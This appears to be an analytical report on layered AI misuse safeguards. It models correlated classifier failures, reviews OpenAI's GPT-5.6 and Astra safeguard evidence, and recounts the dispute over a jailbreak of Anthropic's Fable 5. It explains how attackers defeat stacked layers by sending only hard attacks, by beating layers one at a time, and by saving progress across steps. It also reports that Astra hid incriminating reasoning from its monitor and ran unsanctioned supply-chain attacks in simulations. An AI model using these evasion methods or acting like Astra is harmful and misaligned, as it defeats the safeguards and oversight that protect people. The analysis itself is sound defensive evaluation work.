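In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained how programmers who work separately can produce programs that fail on the same inputs. Their explanation also applies to two layers of safeguards, where an attack succeeds only if both layers miss it.

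Let a(x) be the chance that layer A misses attack x, b(x) the chance that layer B misses it, and q(x) the share of all attacks that are of type x. The overall failure rates are

ā = Σ q(x) a(x) and b̄ = Σ q(x) b(x).

Suppose that neither layer influences the other, so that for any particular attack the chance that both miss it is a(x)b(x). Averaging over all attacks gives

P(both miss) = Σ q(x) a(x) b(x).

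Covariance measures whether the two layers tend to do badly on the same attacks:

Cov(a, b) = Σ q(x) [a(x) − ā] [b(x) − b̄].

Multiplying out the brackets turns the right-hand side into Σ q(x) a(x) b(x) − ā b̄, and therefore

P(both miss) = ā b̄ + Cov(a, b).

The first term is the familiar product. Eckhardt and Lee assume that all versions come from a single population of programmers, so a(x) and b(x) are the same function, and the covariance becomes the variance of difficulty across inputs. A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Inputs differ in difficulty in any realistic problem, so programs from the same population will fail together more often than the product predicts, even if the programmers never communicate. When one layer misses an attack, the attack is probably hard, so the next layer is also more likely to miss it.

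Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to teams that develop their versions by different methods. The two functions can then differ, and the covariance can be positive, zero or negative.

### Easy and hard attacks

Suppose each of two layers passes 1% of easy attacks and 80% of hard ones, and 5% of attacks are hard. Each layer's failure rate is

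0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 80% = 4.95%.

Multiplying 4.95% by itself gives about 0.25%. The true joint rate is

0.95 × (1%)² + 0.05 × (80%)² ≈ 3.2%,

about 13 times as high. Almost all of it is covariance.

More layers of the same kind do little to help:

| Layers | Product of the failure rates | True joint rate | Joint rate if attackers send only hard attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.95% | 4.95% | 80% |
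| 2 | 0.25% | 3.2% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.012% | 2.6% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.6% | 33% |

The last column matters most for misuse. In the radar experiment, a random generator chose the inputs, so q(x) was fixed. Attackers choose their own q(x), and one who has learnt which attacks are hard to block will stop sending the easy ones. Against two layers, this attacker succeeds in 64% of attempts and needs fewer than two tries on average. A test of the same two layers on the original mix of attacks would still give a success rate of 3.2%.

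### When diversity beats independence

Covariance is negative when one layer tends to catch the attacks that the other tends to miss. Suppose half of all attacks use requests that look dangerous and the other half use innocent-looking requests that lead to dangerous answers. An input classifier misses 1% of the first kind and 19% of the second. An output classifier misses 19% of the first kind and 1% of the second. Each misses 10% overall, so the product of their miss rates is 1%. But the joint miss rate is 1% × 19% = 0.19% for both kinds of attack, so the covariance is −0.81 percentage points.

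Another advantage of this pair over an independent one is that switching from one kind of attack to the other doesn't help the attacker, because the joint rate is the same for both.

A developer would find it difficult to rely on this. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. They mention an experiment with deliberately planted errors that showed negative correlation, but they call it rather contrived. Attackers can also look for a third kind of attack that is hard for both layers to catch, as red teamers did with Anthropic's first pair of classifiers. If both classifiers in the example missed 19% of such attacks, the joint miss rate would be 3.6% for anyone using those attacks.

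Two different methods usually do better than one method used twice, even when covariance stays positive. In Littlewood and Miller's model, if two layers are equally good on average and equally variable, the worst case is when each input is as difficult for one layer as for the other.

### Search costs that add

Independence between layers doesn't always protect a system against someone searching for a jailbreak. Suppose two independent layers each fail on 1% of tries. If the attacker learns only whether the whole attempt worked, both layers must fail on the same try, which takes 10,000 tries on average. But if the attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt, and keep whatever defeated one layer while working on the other, the search takes about 100 tries per layer, or 200 in total.

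An attacker needs about 1/pᵏ tries to get past k layers that each fail with probability p if all of them must be defeated at once, and about k/p if they can be defeated separately. For three layers at 1%, that is a million tries or 300. The lower figure assumes that the separate solutions still work when combined, which may not be true. A developer can also make separate searches harder by returning the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request. Without evidence on both points, a relying module should use the lower figure, k/p.

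McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report in *STACK* that layered safeguards which had cut attack success to 0% let a stronger attack succeed 71% of the time.

### Shared causes of failure

The derivation assumed that the layers don't influence each other once the attack is given. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for cases where a single cause disables several components. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. AI safeguards can share several causes of failure:

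- **The base model.** A developer may train a classifier from the same base model as the assistant. If that model misunderstands an unusual dialect or notation, the assistant may fail to recognise a harmful request and the classifier may then let it through.
- **Training data.** Refusal training and classifiers may draw on the same collection of known jailbreaks, so both can be weak against methods missing from it.
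- **The policy text.** If the written policy omits a dangerous activity, every layer trained on it will treat that activity as permitted. Knight and Leveson had a carefully corrected specification and don't think it caused their joint failures. A developer with a flawed policy would have this problem on top of theirs.
- **A blind spot among the staff.** The people who write the tests may overlook the same danger as the people who build the safeguards. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind joint failures, and they suggest this kind of shared oversight as the reason.

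Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, look for weaknesses shared by seven techniques for alignment, a related field that aims to keep AI systems themselves from causing harm. They ask which of seven conditions could make each technique fail. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability and a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals.

Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from people, on feedback from another AI, or under the supervision of a weaker system. Dung and Mai find that these share almost all their failure modes, largely because all three belong to the same standard training process. Two other techniques complement each other better: having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and changing a model's internal representations directly. Of the seven conditions, only dangerous generalisation from training clearly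 threatens both.

In the paper's illustration, ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument instead of measured failures. It also covers techniques other than misuse safeguards, so a developer can't take a covariance from it. The method is still worth copying, because a safeguards team could list its layers against possible causes of failure in an afternoon, and any cause that affects every layer would be an obvious place to start testing.

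### Capped claims in nuclear safety

A reactor protection system may have two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down, which closely matches layered safeguards, where any one layer can block a request. Littlewood and colleagues show how a regulator can set a "claim limit" for such a system. The regulator divides the situations the system may face into classes, multiplies the two channels' failure rates within each class, and averages the products, weighted by how common each class is. The designers may not claim a joint failure rate below that average.

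In the earlier example, the classes are easy and hard attacks, and the limit is 3.2% instead of 0.25%. Using this limit prevents one known form of overclaiming, but the true failure rate may be higher. If some hard attacks are harder than others, the same problem recurs within that class and the limit is still too low.

Regulators can also limit the reliability figure used in the risk calculation for the whole plant. The software-based protection system of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B had a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. A later study found that one in 1,000 would still leave the plant's risk tolerable, and the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate accepted that weaker figure. A safety case that needs only one in 1,000 doesn't depend on a stronger claim that may be impossible to prove.

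According to Littlewood and colleagues, engineers must see a system handle about 4,600 realistic demands without a failure to be 99% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. For at most one failure in 10,000, they need about 46,000. Engineers completed a test of this type for Sizewell B.

Civil aviation is similarly cautious about redundancy in software. Its guidelines let a company claim a benefit from diverse software only if the company demonstrates that benefit. Airbus used diverse software in the A320 family, but the aircraft's certification did not rely on that diversity.

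A reviewer could treat Heron in the same way. If it had three layers that each missed 1% of attacks, multiplication would give one failure in a million. The reviewer could cap the claim at one in 1,000 and still require 4,600 failed attacks on the complete system to support it. But attackers, unlike reactor faults, will shift to the class of attack that gets through most often, so the cap would have to apply to that class separately.

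### Evidence for partial credit

Refusing all credit for a second layer would be too harsh, given how much a second program helped in the 1986 experiment. The most direct evidence is a conditional block rate, which is the share of attacks that the second layer stops among those the first has missed. The joint failure rate is then

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed),

which is true whether or not the layers are independent. In the example with easy and hard attacks, the second layer blocks about 95% of all attacks but only 35% of those that get past the first. The calculation is 4.95% × 65%, or 3.2% again.

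In Anthropic's test on bounty prompts, the attack success rate was 14% with refusal training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier added as well. The input classifier stopped about 86% of the attacks that refusal training had missed, and the output classifier stopped 75% of the remainder. A safety case can credit both classifiers with those rates for that set of prompts, though the prompts were fixed in advance.

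Measuring conditional block rates takes a large test because the first layer removes most of the attacks. Of 1,000 attacks in the example, only about 50 would reach the second layer. If that layer stopped 17 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its conditional block rate would be about 22% to 48%.

Testing the whole stack avoids the calculation, because testers count only the attacks that get through every layer. If the testers can adapt, the result also reflects an attacker's ability to concentrate on hard attacks or defeat layers one at a time. But the result applies only to the combination of layers tested. If Heron's developer replaces one classifier with another that has the same block rate, the covariance may change, and so may the joint failure rate. Separate contracts for refusal training and classifiers therefore can't support a claim about the pair. Heron's safeguard module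 needs a further guarantee about joint failure, and that guarantee should expire when either layer changes.

Varied designs deserve some credit, but less than measurements do. A developer can build its layers from different base models and different data, as OpenAI partly does by separating refusal training from classifier training. Constitutional Classifiers++ also varies its layers by pairing a probe with a classifier. Such variety makes low covariance more plausible but doesn't measure it. The 1986 programmers had varied backgrounds and worked at two universities 3,000 miles apart, yet every correlated failure involved programs from both universities.

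A more diverse layer can also be too weak to be worth choosing. Suppose the developer in the example replaces its second layer with one of a very different design that misses 70% of easy and hard attacks alike. The covariance falls to zero, but the joint failure rate rises from 3.2% to about 3.5%. The new pair is still better against someone who sends only hard attacks, letting through 56% instead of 64%.

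## The layered safeguard argument for GPT-5.6

OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026 with five kinds of misuse safeguard, but published separate measurements for only two of them. A reader can treat the system card as a modular safety case, though OpenAI did not write it as one. In one module, OpenAI assesses the models' capabilities and places them below "Critical", the top level of its Preparedness Framework (its policy on severe risks). Another module describes the likely attackers and their routes to severe harm. In the safeguard module, OpenAI concludes that the layered safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The decision to release the models relies on all three modules.

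The card publicly summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used when it recommended release, so outsiders can read the main claims but not all the context that limits them.

### The evidence for each layer

OpenAI gives the following evidence in the July card. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a system flags.

| Layer | Stated effectiveness | Test behind it | Can an outsider rely on it? |
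|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Sol responds safely to 94.3% of severe biology prompts and 98.1% of cyber prompts from real use | Fixed prompts, with the other safeguards off | For comparing versions, but not against adaptive attackers |
| Activation classifiers | No separate figure | None described | No |
| Real-time scanning | Recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity | Deliberately hard examples, checked by experts | Partly, since there is no false-alarm rate or breakdown by model |
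| Detection across conversations | No figure | None described | No |
| Vetted access | No figure | None described | No |

The activation classifiers monitor Sol's and Terra's internal activity. A request with disguised wording may still produce a recognisable pattern in that activity, so these classifiers could catch attacks that text classifiers miss. OpenAI does not report how often they do.

These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers for each one. A new round of refusal training changes the model's weights and perhaps the patterns that the classifiers have learnt to detect, which links two layers that a safety case might treat as separate. A contract for the classifier layer should therefore expire whenever the model changes. Luna has no activation classifiers, and OpenAI published only one set of recall figures, so a reader can't tell how well scanning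 works on Luna.

The scanning system checks both prompts and answers. In biology, its recall is 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on answers and 94.8% overall. OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but the figure is higher than the other two, so it presumably counts cases that either check caught. If so, both checks missed 5.2% of cases, about four times the 1.3% (12.3% × 10.3%) expected if they failed independently. In cybersecurity, both missed 19.4%, compared with an expected 5.1%. On this reading, the answer check catches 79.8% of all harmful cyber cases but only about 23% of those the prompt check missed, so the two checks' failures clearly have positive covariance.

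Detection across conversations depends on knowing who sent each request. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier for each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole company. If a company leaves out the identifier, an attacker can hide among its other customers.

OpenAI published a measurement of vetted access in September. With ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate a security flaw. With the safeguards for approved Daybreak Blue users, it completed 90%. The ordinary safeguards block a lot of dangerous work, but an attacker who gets through the identity checks can avoid most of these restrictions.

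### What refusal training adds

For biology, OpenAI trains the model not to help with high-risk laboratory work that is part of many routes to a weapon, even when it also has legitimate uses. The training examples come from real conversations, synthetic ones, and mixtures of the two based on threat scenarios. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added examples in areas where earlier models had refused too much or too little.

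Refusals of harmless advanced biology requests fell from 8.3% in GPT-5.5 to 1.1% in Sol, but unsafe responses to severe prompts rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. OpenAI calls this increase of about a third a slight regression.

In cybersecurity, the model may teach, debug and help a person look for flaws in code. It should decline to run long autonomous searches for flaws, or to combine several flaws in an attack on someone else's live system. The distinction depends on how much of the work the model does by itself and who owns the target, and both may be unclear from a single request.

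OpenAI tests refusals with the production safeguards off to check that the model's own behaviour is good enough. With the classifiers on, a weakness in refusal training could go unnoticed until an attacker got past them. Testing the model alone avoids this problem, but the results are for a configuration that OpenAI doesn't offer to users.

One of these is a worst-case test of the kind OpenAI later used for Astra, in which the model fails if any of n adaptive attempts produces an unsafe answer. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of producing one, the model passes 99.5% of the time at one attempt, 61% at 100 and 0.7% at 1,000. Grading errors also accumulate. If the grader wrongly marks 0.5% of safe attempts as unsafe, the recorded pass rate at 100 attempts drops from 61% to 37%.

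OpenAI expects scores to vary more at high budgets for this reason, and calls the results "directional rather than definitive". Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5, so if GPT-5.6 was harder for adaptive attackers to misuse than its predecessor, most of the gain must have come from the safeguard layers around the model.

In a harsher test that OpenAI reported in September, Sol refused only 10.3% of severe biology prompts that other AI models had written specifically to break earlier GPT models. The gap between 94.3% and 10.3% shows how much a refusal score depends on the choice of prompts.

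The choice also changes any estimate for the whole stack. The July figures give miss rates of 5.7% for refusal training and 5.2% for scanning, which multiply to 0.3%. With the September miss rate of 89.7% for refusal training, the product is 4.7%. Even the 4.7% figure assumes that scanning works as well on the September prompts as on its own test set, and OpenAI has not reported whether it does.

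### "More than the sum of its parts"

OpenAI describes the stack as "more than the sum of its parts". Block rates can't sensibly be added, since two layers that each stop 60% of attacks would then stop 120%. A reviewer could instead test whether the layers together miss a smaller share of attacks than the product of their separate miss rates. This would require negative covariance between the layers' misses, but the figures for scanning prompts and answers suggest positive covariance.

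OpenAI could support the claim by sending the same attacks to versions of the system with different layers disabled. Switching refusal training, activation classifiers and scanning on or off gives eight combinations. OpenAI would also need adaptive attackers to search for jailbreaks in each version, because a layer that adds little against fixed prompts might still make jailbreaks take much longer to find. Such tests are feasible, since OpenAI gave AISI model variants with some guardrails removed, and selectively turned off other protections, for earlier tests of its biology safeguards.

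The card contains one good measurement of layers working together. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and tested it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with the jailbreak and no blocking, so the jailbreak barely reduced its capability. With the jailbreak and the blocking layers on, Sol solved 10.0%. The blocking layers therefore stopped about 88% of the tasks that an attacker could otherwise have completed after defeating refusal training.

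OpenAI then improved the safeguards until the same attack succeeded on none of the tasks. Both results are useful, but they cover a single attack, which OpenAI had already studied before the retest.

### Barriers along a chain of steps

OpenAI argues that an attacker must complete a chain of steps to cause severe harm, and that its safeguards place barriers throughout the chain, so completing one step should not be enough. OpenAI's cyber threat model covers three kinds of catastrophe: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking.

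OpenAI expects an attacker's effort to rise exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. That is true only if one failure forces the attacker to start over. Suppose an attack takes 100 exchanges and a jailbreak works 90% of the time on each. An attacker who has to start over after every failure needs about 38,000 runs on average. An attacker who can save progress and retry only the failed exchange needs about 111 tries, and that number grows only in proportion to the length of the attack. Bans could make retrying harder, but OpenAI has not published how many retries an account gets.

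Supporting the claim about the chain would require listing the steps in each scenario and estimating an attacker's chance of passing each step after passing the others. Block rates measured separately for each step can't provide these estimates, because one jailbreak may work at every step. OpenAI reports that some of AISI's jailbreaks let Sol complete long tasks that involved finding and exploiting security flaws. The refusals and classifiers along the chain would offer little resistance to an attacker with one of those jailbreaks.

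OpenAI might still notice the activity and ban the account, and the attacker might still lack the money or skill for the rest of the operation. In tests, Sol and Terra could find flaws and build parts of exploits, but could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets. This limit is a good reason to expect less harm from GPT-5.6, but it belongs in the capability module. A relying module that also credited it to the safeguards would be counting the same evidence twice.

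### Ten times the blocking and 700,000 GPU-hours

OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. OpenAI does not describe a test behind this figure or say how much harmful activity still gets through.

Suppose Heron's old classifiers blocked 1,000 conversations a day and its new ones block 10,000. If attackers start 1,200 harmful conversations a day, at least 8,800 of the 10,000 blocks are false alarms. If they start 50,000, at least 40,000 get through. Blocks increase tenfold in both cases, so the increase can't measure residual risk.

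Most of the increase probably comes from blocking a wider range of activity. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's reasoning monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's in offline tests, and a system that already caught most harmful examples couldn't catch ten times as many. OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter safeguards hinder legitimate users, and lets them retry blocked prompts on less capable models.

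OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, or about a month of computing on 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips. This shows serious effort but not how well the safeguards worked. To estimate the chance that another search would succeed, a reviewer would need to know how many separate searches OpenAI ran, how many jailbreaks they found, how much computing each discovery took, and which version of the safeguards each search targeted.

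The searches found at least one universal jailbreak, so the total can't be treated as 700,000 hours without a discovery. It also doesn't set a lower limit on the time a human expert needs to find one.

### The outside tests and the decision to release

AISI, which had a privileged view of the safeguards, tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds. OpenAI tried to address its findings after each round, but AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every one. The jailbreaks appeared not to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive hacking.

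By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI does not say how long each round of searching took, though those times would help show how much the fixes had achieved. Suppose there are N jailbreaks left, all equally easy to find, and each fix removes one. Two fixes would triple the average search time if N is 3, but lengthen it by only about 2% if N is 100.

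Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch, but doesn't say how many there were. OpenAI initially tested for a universal jailbreak by checking whether a method produced forbidden output on multiple examples, a looser standard than FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters. It then tried the successful attacks on longer cybersecurity tasks.

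In a comparison that OpenAI published later, safeguarded Sol refused 66.2% of the requests in SecureBio's biosecurity test that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and allowed 99% of the harmless ones. The 66.2% may partly reflect a disagreement about what to forbid, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's 94.8% recall. But a risk assessor who used SecureBio's definition of harm could not rely on OpenAI's figure.

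OpenAI's case for release could stand even if AISI found problems. OpenAI cited limits on what the models could do and argued that broad access would help defenders more than attackers, because GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. It also promised continuous automated testing and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

These are reasonable grounds for accepting some risk, but they don't show that residual uplift is below a stated limit. A release can benefit defenders more than attackers and still add more expected damage than Heron's $5 million. The balance may also change, and OpenAI warns that the defenders' opportunity may narrow as offensive capabilities improve. A safety case that uses this argument should therefore expire when tests show that a model can reliably exploit the flaws it finds.

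### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

Less than two months after the GPT-5.6 launch, OpenAI had a model to which one of these arguments no longer applied. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help.
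- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

In expert-led tests, Astra broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular, an outside security lab, observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. OpenAI still had to argue for Astra's release without the capability limit that had supported its case for GPT-5.6.

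OpenAI has since broadened the threat model it used for GPT-5.6. It still gives priority to reusable jailbreaks, but now also counts narrow failures that enable an important step towards severe harm. The GPT-5.6 argument gave narrow cyber jailbreaks much less weight. The broader model considers attackers who split permissible work across accounts and products, and those who take over a trusted user's identity.

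OpenAI also strengthened refusal training. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts in OpenAI's fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol, and 98.2% in the severe biology set, compared with 10.3%. The prompts were designed to break earlier models, which makes Sol look unusually weak, but half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so the gain isn't just memorisation. On cyber conversations from real use, however, Astra's safety score was slightly lower than Sol's (97.0% against 98.3%).

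In SecureBio's results, Astra's safeguards also refused more of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse (82.9%, up from 66.2%), but the share of harmless requests they allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%.

When an account looks risky, Astra now refuses a wider range of cyber requests and OpenAI's monitors examine more context. This lets the layers strengthen one another, because detection in one conversation can lead to stricter refusals in the next. But an attacker the account monitor misses faces only the ordinary refusals, so a safety case should credit the stricter setting only for the share of attackers that OpenAI flags.

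OpenAI's red teaming of Astra again found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations. Four private organisations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's account of these tests does not include a jailbreak search by AISI, so Astra has no published equivalent of the test that most clearly exposed GPT-5.6's weaknesses.

OpenAI estimates that one measured part of the automated testing used 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the model under attack. The lower total doesn't mean Astra had a weaker test, because the figure leaves out much of the work and OpenAI's attacking software had become more efficient.

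At the Critical level, OpenAI must also protect against harmful cyber actions that Astra takes without authorisation. This needs a separate module because safeguards against malicious users may do nothing when the model acts on its own. OpenAI relies on alignment training and a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop its work. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Later that month, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through its suppliers, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

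OpenAI has since extended these safeguards to other products. Before it launched "dots", a set of always-on agents that use Astra, it compared their safeguards with those in its programming tool Codex. Both products blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and red teaming. For high-risk cyber activity, the rates were 87.5% in dots and 85% in Codex. A safeguard contract should require a comparison like this before it covers a new product.

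OpenAI considers GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna less dangerous than Astra, and adopted the same safeguards for them as for the corresponding GPT-5.6 models. It published new refusal scores for both in an appendix to the Astra card, but no new recall figures for the scanning system. A risk assessor who applied the July recall figures to GPT-6 Sol would be relying on tests of a system built around a different model.

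## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a disputed jailbreak

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 after a US government order prompted by a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic and the government disagreed about what the jailbreak could do, and they had never agreed on what Anthropic's safeguards were supposed to guarantee. A month later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing.

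### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Anthropic released one model in two forms on 9 June. Mythos 5, which has its cyber safeguards lifted, went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied.

At launch, Anthropic said that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, and that outside red teams had found none that worked on long tasks. It added that AISI had made progress towards one during a brief initial test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them at scale.

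Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, gives a larger total of thousands of hours of red teaming by the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow ones. The statement does not mention that AISI had made partial progress towards a universal jailbreak before its time ran out. Anthropic's claim that none had been found was still true, but a risk assessor would want to know about that progress.

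The 12 June statement also changed the definition of a universal jailbreak, from a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards to one that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. The new definition is easier to meet, so the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak was stronger than it had been at launch three days earlier.

Anthropic also reported at launch that its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. It noted under the graph that the tests involved no attempts to evade the safeguards. Anyone who read only the headline result would have missed this limit, just as a reader could miss that the avionics claim covered only two partitions.

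### From Amazon's report to redeployment

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the jailbreak within days of the launch. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's leading models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

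The accounts of 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Fortune (2026) quotes White House adviser David Sacks as saying that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

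The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign staff, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman describe as a limited release to "trusted" users. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after what CyberScoop calls an agreement with the Commerce Department on new guardrails and classifiers. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic disabled it.

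The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before the launch, and that Anthropic had damaged trust by adding about 50 organisations to its Mythos access list. Those concerns would help explain why the order included Mythos 5. Anthropic has already lifted that model's cyber safeguards, so its safety depends on who gets access to it, not on whether users can bypass those safeguards.

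### Two accounts of what the jailbreak could do

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The administration's description is much more alarming. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached parts of the Mythos model that threaten national security. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If that is right, the safeguards failed at their main purpose.

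Officials had some reason for caution even if the order was wrong. A credible partner had found a way past the safeguards within three days of release, and nobody could know in a few hours how much further the method would go. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

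In response, Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models.

The comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because a strong model and a weak one can get the same results on easy problems and very different results on hard ones. Suppose Amazon's researchers had found ten vulnerabilities, chosen at random from everything the technique could reveal, and weaker models could find all ten. With 95% confidence, up to about 26% of what the technique could reveal might still be beyond those models, because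 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. A more direct test would use the technique on problems that only Mythos 5 can solve. If Fable 5 still failed, the safeguards would be protecting the abilities that matter.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports her view that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. Anthropic had asked her to do the review, but she had read the report, unlike most of the people arguing about it.

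Moussouris also signed an open letter to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. SC Media gives its title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that removing them would hurt defenders. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed. The letter's organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, said the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive research.

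The government's own testers appear to have been reassured by the end. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic's repair. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", including the one on the market when the department issued the order. But Anthropic reports no figures from CAISI's tests, so a module that relies on the safeguards' effectiveness can't make much use of this finding.

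### The safety margin

Anthropic says the bypass worked only on requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which the classifiers block as a precaution. Because of this margin, some jailbreaks can succeed without reaching anything dangerous.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger. Requests that score above 70 are harmful, but the developer blocks everything above 40. A jailbreak that lowers every score by 20 points would let through requests that normally score up to 60, none of which are harmful. With a threshold of 70, the same jailbreak would let through requests that normally score up to 90, including harmful ones.

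In general, if the threshold is θ, harm starts above h, and the jailbreak lowers the apparent score by δ, all harmful requests stay blocked as long as

δ ≤ h − θ.

The right-hand side is the width of the margin. A wider margin tolerates a stronger jailbreak but blocks more legitimate work. Signatories of the open letter said Fable 5's protections were so aggressive that security professionals were joking about them on launch day.

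A jailbreak can therefore breach the margin without breaching a guarantee about harmful requests. It does show that δ is greater than zero, and nobody knows how large δ could become if somebody kept improving the method. Real jailbreaks also don't lower every score by the same amount. After a breach, a developer should test nearby harmful requests, even if the first outputs were harmless.

Whether Amazon's finding stayed inside the safety margin is also debatable. After redeployment, Anthropic published a list that divides cyber activity into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find counts as low-risk dual use, a category that largely overlaps with the safety margin. Developing exploits counts as high-risk dual use, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The code demonstrating an exploit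 therefore seems to belong in a category that Anthropic means to block. Anthropic could answer that minor jailbreaks sometimes elicit ambiguous behaviour, and that any of the other models would have produced the same code.

### A guarantee that did not match the decision

Anthropic never wrote its claim as a contract, but its public statements contain most of the clauses. The government's side is less clear because the order gave no specific details of the national security concern, so the table's version of it is inferred from what officials did and said.

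| Clause | What Anthropic offered | What the government acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks covered | Universal ones, which should be very expensive to produce | Any bypass that reaches dangerous cyber capabilities, however narrow |
| Capabilities covered | Those that other available models lack | Cyber help from a model at Mythos level |
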